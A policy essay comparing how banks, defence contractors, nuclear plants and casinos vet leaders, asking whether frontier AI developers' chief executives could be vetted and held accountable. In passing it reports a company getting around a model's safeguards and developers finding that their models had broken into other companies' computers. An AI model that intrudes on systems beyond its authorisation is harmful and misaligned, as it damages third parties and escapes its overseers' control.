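A developer could publish nearly all of this. To address Apple's objection about rivals recruiting its executives, the developer could list job titles instead of names, though the title "president" would not hide much at a company with only one.

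## How other industries vet their leaders and what AI developers face

A frontier AI developer can normally appoint a new leader without outside approval, whereas a British bank needs its regulators' permission before a new chief executive can start. Vetting means checking a person's record, competence, interests and vulnerabilities, before or during their time in a post, by someone with the power to refuse or remove them. This excludes newspaper investigations, however thorough, because journalists don't have that power.

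Vetting rules differ in whom they cover, what they check, who judges the result, what happens to people who fail and whether anyone repeats the check later. Coverage is easy to overlook. A strict check on everyone who enters a reactor building may never apply to the chief executive, who works in an office 200 miles away.

### Banks

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was still low after the 2008 crisis. It covers banks' chief executives, chairs and heads of finance and risk, among others. The bank first checks the candidate, including their criminal record and references from recent employers, and then applies to the regulators for approval. The regulators use a fit-and-proper test to judge whether the person is honest, competent and financially sound enough for a senior post. The bank must then review at least once a year whether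 the person is still fit.

Outright refusals are rare. *Theme 1*, a set of figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, shows that 6,252 of 6,780 applications for senior managers (92%) succeeded in 2024/25. The applications came from all kinds of financial firms, including banks. Most applications that fail are withdrawn by the applicant. The FCA's *OE-M02* also lists 12 new firms that the regulator turned away that year, two of them because of their senior managers' competence, capacity or fitness.

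The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses the directors and some senior staff of the euro area's largest banks. It looks at their experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and at whether the board has the right mix of skills. Banks submitted 1,672 names in 2025, and an assessment took 113 days on average. The ECB had concerns in about 41% of its assessments, but attached formal requirements or recommendations to only about 9% of its decisions. Banks withdrew 30 names, fewer than 2% of the year's total, after the ECB signalled that it might reject them.

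These figures could mean that the regulators approve nearly everyone with little scrutiny. They could also mean that banks avoid nominating people who would fail, and nobody counts the candidates a bank quietly dropped. The ECB's figures at least show that it has options besides approval and rejection, such as approving a director on condition that they give up another job.

Britain is loosening its rules. In the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), ministers decided that regulators should be able to let firms check some senior managers themselves and notify the regulator instead of seeking its approval. Those managers' duties would not change. The government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms, some of which had complained that approvals were slow and that personal accountability put off American recruits. Most of the organisations it consulted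 were financial firms or their trade bodies, which had an interest in lighter rules. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the necessary bill was before the House of Lords. The EU, by contrast, has been adding requirements for large banks. In February its banking authority, the EBA (2026), consulted on revised guidelines for assessing their leaders.

### Defence contractors

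An American company that handles classified information needs its own clearance, which depends on the people who run it. The US federal regulation *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) requires three officials to hold personal clearances: the senior management official (usually the chief executive), the security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme. Government investigators examine their foreign ties, debts, criminal conduct and honesty, among other things. Automated checks of official and financial records continue for as long as they hold a clearance.

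eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* also covers majority owners and anyone else who can influence the company's management. The government can require them to be cleared, or it can let the board pass a resolution that formally excludes them from secrets. The board must affirm that the person won't have access and can't adversely affect how the company carries out classified contracts. If the senior management official changes, the new one can start work while the clearance is pending, as long as the board passes a temporary exclusion and a cleared employee covers the security duties. A company that can't meet the rules can lose its clearance and has to return or dispose of its classified material. The government can also take the milder step of stopping it from winning new classified contracts until it fixes the problem.

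Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Isn't Allowed To Know About SpaceX's Spy Satellites* reported that Musk, who leads SpaceX, had held a top-secret clearance since 2022 but could not join discussions of some classified projects. According to Dodds in the *Independent*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that the company's lawyers had advised executives not to seek a higher clearance for Musk, because applying could put his existing one at risk. The *Journal* relied at least partly on unnamed sources, and it described a precaution by lawyers, with no government finding against Musk.

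Keeping secrets from a leader works for a spy satellite because engineers can build it without the chief executive knowing what it does. It would help much less at an AI developer, where the main worry is what the leader decides. The board's promise that an excluded person can't affect the work is also hard to believe when that person is a founder with voting control. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an early version of its prospectus, said that Musk's shares let him elect the entire board, so he would have chosen any directors who tried to exclude him.

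The method suits the risk of compromise better. A chief executive has little need for a personal copy of a model's weights. If engineers keep the weights where no single person can copy them, a spy who blackmails the chief executive gets much less.

### Nuclear plants

American nuclear facilities that hold classified information have a rule much like the defence one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* always requires the senior management official and the security officer to have clearances, but lets the company either clear other key managers or exclude them from classified access.

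Power plants also have a broader vetting system, based on access instead of rank. Anyone who wants to enter a plant's protected areas without an escort must first satisfy the operating company that they are trustworthy and reliable. The company checks their identity, work history, credit and criminal record, and arranges a psychological assessment and a drug and alcohol test. Once they have access, they face random drug and alcohol tests, a yearly review by a supervisor and new record checks every few years. Staff must also report colleagues who behave worryingly. A technician who arrives confused and angry can lose access that day while the company investigates the cause. The commission has been rewriting its regulations since a presidential order in May 2025, so some of these details may change.

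A nuclear utility's chief executive who never asks for unescorted access can avoid this vetting. Reactor operators also need a personal licence, which requires a written exam and an operating test, but the chief executive doesn't have to pass any exam on reactors.

Continual observation might be the most useful part for an AI developer, because people change after they are appointed. A founder who passed every check in 2021 may have large debts or a dangerous new friend by 2026. Plants can rely on supervisors to notice, but a chief executive's only supervisors are directors who see them a few times a year. Subordinates see the chief executive daily, but they would be taking a risk by reporting their boss. Anthropic's recommendation that developers restrict or monitor staff up to and including the chief executive has the same problem.

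### Casinos

Casino regulation is the strictest of the four with owners. Nevada and New Jersey set up their systems largely to keep organised crime out, so they examine both a casino company and the people behind it. Key executives and large shareholders hand over tax returns, bank records and details of past business partners, and they pay for the investigation. In Nevada, anyone who acquires more than a tenth of the votes in a listed casino company normally has to apply for approval, though some institutional investors can get a waiver.

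Applicants have to show good character, honesty and integrity, and regulators can reject them without showing that they are criminals. If two witnesses give opposite accounts of where an applicant's money came from and nobody can establish the truth, the application fails, even though the same evidence would be too weak for a criminal conviction. Nevada treats a licence as a privilege that it can revoke, and it can reconsider someone's suitability at any time. A person found unsuitable has to leave and may have to sell their shares.

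| | Who needs approval | What the check covers | Who judges | If the person fails | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British banks | Chief executive, chair and other senior managers | Honesty, competence and finances | Regulators | They can't take the post | At least yearly, by the bank |
| Large euro-area banks | Directors and some senior staff | Experience, reputation, conflicts, time and the board's mix of skills | ECB | Refusal, or approval with conditions | When important new facts emerge |
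| US defence contractors | Senior official, security officials and others with influence | Foreign ties, debts, conduct and honesty | The government | Exclusion from secrets, or the company's clearance is at risk | Continuous |
| US nuclear plants | Anyone with unescorted access | Record, credit, psychology, drugs and alcohol | The plant's operator, under federal rules | No unescorted access | Continual observation and periodic record checks |
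| Nevada casinos | Owners and key executives | Character, associates and sources of money | State regulators | They leave and may have to sell shares | Whenever the regulators choose |

Suppose a company in each industry wants a chief executive who has borrowed $40 million from a foreign investor and also runs another business. A bank regulator would ask whether the loan creates a conflict of interest and whether the second job leaves enough time, and might approve the appointment once the candidate had dealt with both. Defence investigators would worry most about what the lender could demand in return. If they refused a clearance, the company would have to make someone else its senior management official or lose its classified work. At a nuclear utility, the loan might never come up unless the candidate wanted unescorted access to the plant. Casino regulators would also ask where the lender's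 money came from, and could reject the candidate because the paperwork was incomplete.

At a frontier developer, the board could ask about the loan if it thought of it. Nobody else would have to.

### The checks that AI leaders face now

Boards commonly commission background checks on people they hire from outside, and can drop a candidate if they find something alarming. But nobody hired the founders who run five of the six developers. Zuckerberg and Musk can also replace any director who raises doubts about them.

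Securities law makes listed companies disclose parts of their leaders' legal history. Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX must tell investors about events from the past ten years, such as bankruptcies, criminal convictions and fraud orders, if they bear on a director's or executive officer's ability or integrity. The rule may not cover Kavukcuoglu, who runs a division of Alphabet but may not count as one of its executive officers. OpenAI and DeepSeek aren't listed, so they don't file these disclosures. But a private American company can lose access to a popular way of raising money if its leaders have certain fraud convictions or orders against them.

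Disclosure can't block an appointment. Investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares or, if they have meaningful voting power, vote against a director. A court can bar someone from running a listed company after a securities fraud, but that is a penalty for past misconduct.

A developer whose staff handle classified information needs a company clearance, which also requires personal clearances. If its leader failed to get one, the developer would be unable to do classified work, and its board might choose someone else. An uncleared person could still run the company and release its models. The weights of a commercial model are not classified, so nobody needs a clearance to train one.

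Journalists and campaigners also examine these leaders. In June 2025 two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, culture and the integrity of its leaders. Much of it came from news reports, court papers and statements by former staff and directors, some of which OpenAI disputes. Such a collection can bring together complaints that each looked minor on their own, much as Sutskever's memo did for OpenAI's directors. But the groups can't demand bank records or question anyone under oath, and Altman had no duty to answer them. They couldn't block anything either, though a future board or regulator could use the collection as a list of questions to ask.

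The board is therefore the only one of these that can refuse someone the job outright. Governments have sometimes played an informal part. For example, according to Nvidia, senior officials reassured its directors about national security before the board reinstated Jensen Huang in November 2026.

### AI laws and proposals mostly vet models

The main AI laws don't require vetting of developers' leaders. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply powerful models, but has no fit-and-proper test for their executives. Its accompanying code of practice does include background checks on staff who could access a model's weights, much like the nuclear approach. California's 2025 law covers safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers, and leaves the choice of leaders to the companies.

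In American policy debates, "vetting" usually means testing models. Sexton's memo *Check Before Launch* (2026) argued for mandatory vetting, meaning a review of each frontier model before release. According to the memo, the FRONTIER Act would give a licensed outside checker that found an imminent risk of catastrophe 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. This would make it harder for a reckless chief executive to release a dangerous model, but the executive would keep the job and could try again with the next model.

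Demis Hassabis came closer to vetting people in July 2026, a month before he stopped running Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The industry would pay for most of it and the federal government would supervise it. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

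FINRA supervises companies and also licenses the people who work in the industry, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes. Brokers must register by name, disclose their legal and disciplinary history and usually pass an exam, and the public can look up their records. Their supervisors generally need to register too. Certain convictions disqualify a person from the business unless FINRA gives special permission.

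Hassabis's proposal leaves out nearly all of this. It has no register of individuals, no exam and no public record. "Vetting key personnel" is only one of several good practices the body would encourage, alongside strong cybersecurity and enough money for safety research. The developers would apparently do the vetting themselves. The proposal doesn't specify whether "key personnel" means the chief executive or the engineers who can copy the weights.

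The other chief executives' proposals have a similar emphasis. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a model from the first day, while Altman preferred a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency that would certify companies and countries. The aviation comparison also leaves out the agency's vetting of people. The FAA licenses pilots and mechanics, and it requires large airlines to fill certain management posts, including director of safety and director of operations, with people who meet set qualifications.

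Outside experts have also focused on models. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) described a plan for a FINRA-style body that the White House was reviewing that July. They raised five unresolved questions, about the body's independence, its handling of secrets, its legitimacy abroad, its access to models and skilled staff, and the weak science of testing. They wanted conflict-of-interest rules for model evaluators but didn't discuss any for developers' leaders.

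None of these plans would license or clear AI executives individually. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024, calling for strict personnel vetting and security clearances at the leading developers to protect their secrets from foreign spies. Such vetting would help guard against staff being compromised, but it would do little about a founder who is loyal and free of debt but has very poor judgement.

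### Political misuse of a veto

A government that can decide who runs an AI company could use that power against its critics. Security clearances have a bad history in this respect. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. His accusers' complaints included his earlier opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022, long after his death, because the process was flawed.

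A recent case is closer to the AI industry. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election while running the federal cybersecurity agency. In the order, Trump accused Krebs of abusing that position and also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs was then an executive. Krebs resigned from the company within days. American courts are very reluctant to review the merits of a clearance decision, so people who lose a clearance this way have little chance of getting the decision reversed.

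AI developers have already had a dispute of this kind over a model. Sexton recounts that in June 2026 the government issued an order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. Officials had not evaluated the model systematically, and later lifted the restrictions without explanation. Sexton asked whether they were inclined to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Pentagon, since OpenAI had a model with similar abilities and received no such order. The suspicion is understandable, but Axios reported that officials also intervened over a later OpenAI model that summer, so inexperience and haste could explain the order as much as favouritism could.

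Official power to approve leaders would probably be worse in one respect than power to approve models, because a developer can fix a model and resubmit it, but a chief executive who has annoyed the president can't easily repair the relationship. Leaders who needed official approval might stop criticising the government, or start praising it. If the industry ran the vetting body instead, rivals who helped to fund and govern it might want to delay a competitor's new chief executive for a few months.

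Good procedure would reduce these dangers. British regulators that refuse to approve a senior manager must issue formal notices, and the person can take the case to an independent tribunal. An AI regulator could have members from more than one party, serving fixed terms. The law could limit it to a short list of grounds for refusal, set a deadline for its decisions and require written reasons. It could also bar refusals based on someone's politics or public statements. Casino law would be a bad model for this procedure because it gives regulators wide discretion and puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

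The British government found that regulators seldom attach conditions to an approval, partly because the formal notices required stigmatise the person. Its answer is to let firms request a conditional or temporary approval, with no notice if the regulator agrees. That could suit an AI developer that needed an acting chief executive quickly.

### Competence, and founders already in charge

Banks have existed for centuries, and regulators have a fair idea of what a competent bank director knows. Nobody has a comparable standard for running a frontier developer. Pichai is a professional manager and Amodei a researcher, and there is no good evidence on which background leads to safer decisions. A rule requiring ten years at a frontier developer would admit hardly anyone except current leaders and their close colleagues.

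Vetting could start with things that don't depend on such a standard. The ECB's most common concerns in 2025 were time commitment, experience and conflicts of interest, and only experience requires a view about what makes someone good at the job. A regulator could ask a chief executive about large debts, foreign business ties and investments in the developer's suppliers without expertise in AI. It could also ask how much time the executive spends on other work. SpaceX warned its investors about the attention Musk gives to other companies, and a European bank director with his commitments would face hard questions about them.

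Regulators might also define competence for a narrower post first, as in aviation. A standard is easier to write for the person who decides whether a safety test is convincing than for a chief executive. Regulatory approval of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and of whoever does similar work at other developers, would also give that person some standing independent of the chief executive, especially if the regulator had to be told the reasons for any dismissal.

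The hardest objection to vetting concerns founders who already run their companies. Refusing a candidate who hasn't started does little damage, but removing Altman or Amodei could set off a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Britain largely avoided this problem in 2016 by letting managers approved under the old rules stay in equivalent jobs. An AI law that did the same would exempt the leaders it was meant to vet for as long as they kept their jobs.

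Casino regulators have been bolder. Around 1980 Caesars World wanted a permanent licence for its casino in Atlantic City. New Jersey's regulators objected that Clifford and Stuart Perlman, the brothers who had built up the company, had done business with men allegedly linked to organised crime. They granted the licence on condition that the Perlmans left. The state's highest court upheld the condition in 1982.

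New Jersey could do this because the company badly wanted a licence from it. American officials have no such licence to withhold from an AI developer, though the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would create one. Even then, a regulator would hesitate to keep a popular model off the market over doubts about one person.

A regulator with doubts about a founder could still approve them on condition that a second person, whom the founder can't dismiss, also signs off on each release. The founder would keep the job, the votes and most of the authority. Employees would have much less reason to walk out than if the founder were dismissed, and their shares would probably lose little value.

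## How well vetting predicts misconduct and bad judgement

Refusing a leader, or approving one with conditions, only makes sense if vetting can show who is likely to behave badly. Whether it can depends on the kind of bad behaviour. In the earlier example of a worrying test result a week before a launch, a dishonest chief executive hides the result from the board, a reckless one believes it and launches anyway, and one with poor judgement studies the evidence honestly but wrongly decides that it is noise.

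Researchers have learned a fair amount about predicting dishonesty, mostly in finance, where regulators keep records of it. They know less about predicting recklessness, and very little about predicting who will judge well in unprecedented situations.

### People with a record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Their measure of misconduct included settled customer complaints, regulators' penalties and departures after allegations, but not complaints that the adviser had won. About 0.6% of advisers had a new case each year, and 7.28% had at least one on their record.

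Financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to have a new case. This was true even when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year. Of the currently registered advisers with a record, 38% had two or more cases. If misconduct were random, the figure would have been about 6.5%.

An old offence predicts much less than a recent one. An adviser's chance of a new case was 11% in the year after an offence, about 4% five years later and 1.5% nine years later.

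A check of past records would also miss most of the people who go on to offend. If 7% of advisers have a record, and they are five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, they account for roughly 35% of new cases (7% × 5). The other 65% or so come from advisers with clean records.

About half of the financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year. Their records were public, so disclosure alone did not keep them out. The problem has persisted, and Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, put the share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen. These findings support giving someone the power to refuse a candidate.

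Founders are harder to check in this way than financial advisers. No previous boss can give a reference for how someone ran a company they started at 25, and a founder with voting control is unlikely to be dismissed. A founder's clean record may only mean that nobody was in a position to record misconduct.

### Traffic offences, luxury goods and affairs

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) ran background checks on chief executives and chief financial officers for *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*. Executives with past legal trouble, from traffic violations to drug charges and domestic violence, were more likely to be named in fraud cases by the US markets regulator, but their companies were no more likely to make honest accounting errors.

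Davidson and colleagues found that chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but fraud by other insiders and accounting errors were more common at their companies. Perhaps leaders who spend freely also run lax companies. The samples were small because background checks were expensive, and the study could only cover fraud that the regulator had caught.

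Some of the most relevant evidence on recklessness comes from Dey (2022), which links even minor traffic tickets and heavy spending among chief executives to insider trading and other risky business activities. But speeding tickets are so common that a regulator that disqualified people for having one would lose many good candidates.

Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, used data that hackers had stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people. Of 1,319 male financial advisers with recent misconduct, 3.3% had paid to use the site, compared with 1.4% of similar advisers without misconduct. The gap was about as large among Chicago police officers. At listed companies whose chief executive or finance chief had paid to use the site, the yearly chance of a shareholder lawsuit or a corrected financial statement was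 about double the usual 5.6%. That result rests on only 95 executives, and a lawsuit or a correction doesn't prove misconduct.

Paying to use the site is a poor test for a job, even though it goes with a doubled risk of misconduct. Checking for it would have missed nearly 97% of the advisers with misconduct. A better reason for a vetting body to ask about secrets is that a blackmailer could use them. For that purpose, whether the leader is hiding something matters much more than whether the behaviour was wrong.

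### Interviews and tests

Psychologists judge a selection tool by how well its scores correlate with later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave new estimates for the common tools, many of them well below the figures employers had relied on for decades. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance of being right, compared with 50% for a coin toss, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

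| Tool | Correlation with job performance | Chance that someone in the top half on the tool is in the top half at the job |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

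In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers in the same way. A friendly conversation between a board and a candidate is usually unstructured, and is much less useful. Years of experience is a weak predictor, which is a problem for regulators because they tend to ask for a lot of it.

The results also vary between workplaces. In about a tenth of settings, the correlation would be below 0.18 for structured interviews and below 0.05 for integrity tests. Combining tools improves prediction. But nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary jobs, where a supervisor can watch many people do similar work. People who could plausibly run a frontier developer are already unusually able and driven, so a test that separates good from bad candidates among thousands of applicants will separate them much less well among five such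 people.

Integrity tests ask people about their honesty or their attitudes to things like theft. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and found an average correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct or other harmful behaviour at work. The correlation was 0.42 for behaviour people reported themselves, but only 0.15 for behaviour in employers' records and 0.11 for behaviour reported by others. Someone who admits to bad attitudes on a test will probably also admit to bad behaviour in a survey, so the 0.42 may partly reflect how frank people are.

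The correlation between integrity test scores and job performance was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in other studies. An earlier analysis, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* by Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), estimated it at 0.41. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their criteria. The lower estimates look safer for vetting, because a regulator cares about what a leader does rather than what the leader would admit to.

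### Narcissism from a distance

Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests for researchers, so Chatterjee and Hambrick (*It's All about Me*, 2007) looked for public signs of narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They recorded how prominently each one featured in press releases and in the annual report's photographs, how often they used words like "I" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the next-highest-paid executive. Those who scored higher on these measures made bolder strategic moves, including more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results swung more widely.

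This measure of narcissism has not held up well, which weakens it as evidence about recklessness. Later researchers found that the signs often agree poorly with one another, and only moderately with a standard questionnaire. In an experiment that put people in a chief executive's position, their scores also depended on how well the company had just done. A large photograph may therefore reflect the company's recent success more than the chief executive's narcissism. Narcissism is also not clearly bad for business, since some of the later studies cited in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) linked it to better company performance.

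Members of the public who diagnose Musk or Altman from interviews use a cruder version of the same method. Both men are constantly in the news because of what their companies do, and advisers may well have drafted some of what they say. Working closely with someone gives much better evidence but does not guarantee agreement. OpenAI's directors and the lawyers who later reviewed their decision to remove Altman disagreed about whether his conduct justified it.

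### Why most flagged candidates would be innocent

Even an accurate test gives many false alarms when few of the people tested would abuse their position. If 20 of 1,000 candidates for top posts (2%) would do so, a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 would flag 16 people correctly and 98 wrongly.

Abusers flagged: 20 × 0.8 = 16

Others flagged: 980 × 0.1 = 98

Share of flagged candidates who are abusers: 16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14%

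About six in seven flagged candidates would have behaved well. The test is still informative, because only 4 of the 886 people who pass would abuse the post, which lowers the risk from 2% to about 0.45%.

Real tools are much less accurate than this one. A test that had a correlation of 0.32 with abuse of the post and also flagged 114 people would catch about a third of the abusers, again assuming bell curves. Only 6% of the people it flagged would be abusers.

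Whether to reject the flagged candidates depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let wrongly rejecting a good leader cost 1 unit, because the next-best candidate is slightly worse, and let accepting an abuser cost K units. Rejecting everyone the first test flags costs 98 units and saves 16K, so it is worthwhile when:

16K > 98, or K > 6.1

The board should ignore the test if an abuser does only three times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. But if an abuser does 100 times as much, rejecting all 114 people prevents 1,600 units of harm and causes 98. An abuser in charge of a frontier developer could easily do about that much harm, so a board choosing between several good outside candidates should be willing to drop one on fairly weak evidence.

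The calculation is different for a founder who already runs the company. If a founder is wrongly removed, the company could lose its staff. That harm might be 50 units instead of 1, and K would then have to be over 300 to justify removal. A milder condition, such as requiring a second signature on releases, lowers the required K again because it does so little harm if the founder is honest. A regulator could justify that condition with much weaker evidence than it would need for a dismissal.

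These calculations leave out fairness to the 98 people who have done nothing wrong, and the risk that a government would use a weak flag as an excuse to refuse a critic. A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate someone than to refuse them. If a second check were equally accurate and independent of the first, about 57% of the people who failed both would be abusers. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes, and refusing only people who failed both would let more abusers through.

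### Have fit-and-proper tests made banks safer?

Very little research seems to isolate the effect of regulators' tests for bank leaders. Rejected candidates never take the job, so nobody can see how they would have behaved. The tests also tend to arrive with other reforms. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, for example, arrived while regulators were also making banks hold more capital and change how they paid bonuses. Any later improvement in bank conduct might therefore have had little to do with the approval step.

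When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two bank regulators, reviewed the regime in 2020, the great majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator. They were also judging the whole regime, which holds named managers responsible for what happens in their area. That accountability may have mattered more than the initial check.

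*Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2004) compared the rules in 107 countries and found little support for relying heavily on official supervision. Rules that made banks publish accurate information and strengthened private investors' oversight did better. The study covered supervision in general, so it is at most an indirect null result for fit-and-proper tests.

The best evidence for licensing individuals in any field comes from an exam for American investment advisers. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) studied a 2010 change that cut the exam's share of questions on rules and ethics. Advisers who had passed the version with more of these questions were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than colleagues at the same firm and place who had passed the other version. The exam seems to have worked more by teaching people what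 was acceptable than by keeping bad people out. A multiple-choice exam seems unlikely to have the same effect on an AI company leader such as Mark Zuckerberg.

In 2010 Britain's regulator at the time approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. It wanted two deputy chairs with financial experience to make up for this. In 2013 the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers told a parliamentary committee that it had assets of about £3 billion when it had £47 billion. Much of the shortfall came from loans the bank had taken on in a merger before he became chair. Still, the regulator knew about his inexperience when it approved him, and its remedy was not enough. A co-signer at an AI developer would need a real veto and the knowledge to use it.

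Requiring more expertise is not a complete answer either, because a competence test could select people with a large appetite for risk, as with the financial experts on bank boards whom Minton and colleagues studied.

### Testing six people

The methods above work on groups, and only six or so people run frontier developers. If each had a 2% chance of being an abuser, the chance that at least one of them was would be:

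1 − 0.98⁶ = 11%

The accurate test from the earlier example would have about a 52% chance of flagging at least one of the six. Most such flags would be wrong, and there would not be hundreds of similar cases to check them against. A bank regulator can at least compare its past approvals with what the managers did later, and adjust its vetting.

Candidates can also tailor their answers to what examiners want. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies of personality tests and found that job applicants scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants. Chatterjee and Hambrick expected the same problem with executives, whose answers about narcissism "would be greatly influenced by social desirability bias" (quoted in the American Management Association's *The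 Chief Egotistical Officer*). The head of an AI developer could hire interview coaches and might have helped to design the test. Bank statements and court records are harder to fake than answers to a personality test.

Another difficulty is that power may change the person who holds it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. Volunteers acted as leaders in a game with real money and decided how to pay themselves and their followers. They could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group worse off overall. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second, with 240 people, also measured honesty. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power.

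If that applies to companies, a check that was accurate when a leader was appointed could be out of date a few years later. But a short game is very different from a decade in charge of a company. The players had little money and no reputation at stake, and no board or journalist was watching them. Some other well-known findings about power have failed to replicate. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, asked 200 people to adopt dominant or submissive postures. Those in dominant postures said they felt more powerful, but took no more risks than the others.

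Davidson and colleagues found that the gap between companies with free-spending and frugal chief executives grew the longer the chief executive stayed. Over the same period, free-spending leaders tended to appoint finance chiefs like themselves, and their boards' monitoring weakened. This looks more like a gradual loss of people who might object than a change in the leader's character. A vetting body could watch for that by asking each year who had left the leader's inner circle and who had replaced them.

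### Judging judgement

As far as the public knows, nobody has yet had to decide whether to release a model that might kill a large number of people, so no candidate has a record of making that decision well. Success in business is a doubtful substitute, because someone who made a fortune by ignoring cautious advice has learned that such advice is usually wrong. That may be true in ordinary business, but it may not hold for decisions about dangerous models.

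Leaders' smaller decisions provide some evidence. Since 2025 developers have delayed models, rewritten their safety frameworks and discovered that their models had broken into other companies' computers. A vetting body could ask a chief executive for records of a few such cases, showing what staff reported, when the leader heard about it, what the leader did next and what happened to the person who raised it. This is close to a structured interview about past behaviour, with documents to check the answers against. It would reveal more than asking leaders whether they take safety seriously, since they would all say yes.

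A simulation would come closer to a work sample. Examiners could give a leader conflicting test results, a launch date and a worried safety team, then watch what the leader asks and whether new evidence changes the decision. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but their trainers know what a pilot should do when an engine fails. Examiners may not know the right decision for a new kind of model, though they could still notice if a leader never asks for the evidence against launching.

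A vetting body could keep out someone with a recent history of fraud, a large hidden debt to a foreign investor or no time for the job, but it would sometimes turn away a person who would have done well. It could not guarantee that an honest founder with a spotless record would make the right decision about a borderline test result. An official certificate of fitness might also make the board less inclined to question that decision. A regulator could limit this danger by publishing what it had checked, such as finances and past conduct, and stating that it had not assessed the leader's judgement about AI.

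## Personal accountability for safety decisions

Vetting produces a guess about how someone will behave, and accountability deals with what they then do. Accountability means that a named person made the decision, must explain it, and can face consequences if the explanation is bad.

Each part of accountability can exist without the others. A chief executive can spend three hours explaining a decision to senators without facing any consequences for it. A board can also punish the wrong person, for example by dismissing its security chief after a theft when the chief executive had refused to fund better security.

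Company liability differs from personal liability because the company pays. California's largest fine for one breach of a safety framework is roughly 0.001 per cent of what Anthropic raised in November 2026. A founder would bear only part of that fine and might keep their job and bonus. Company liability is still useful because hardly any individual could compensate the victims of a large accident.

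### Five ways to hold a manager responsible

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, every approved manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the bank they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of the area where it happened for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. The regulators have to prove the failure. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

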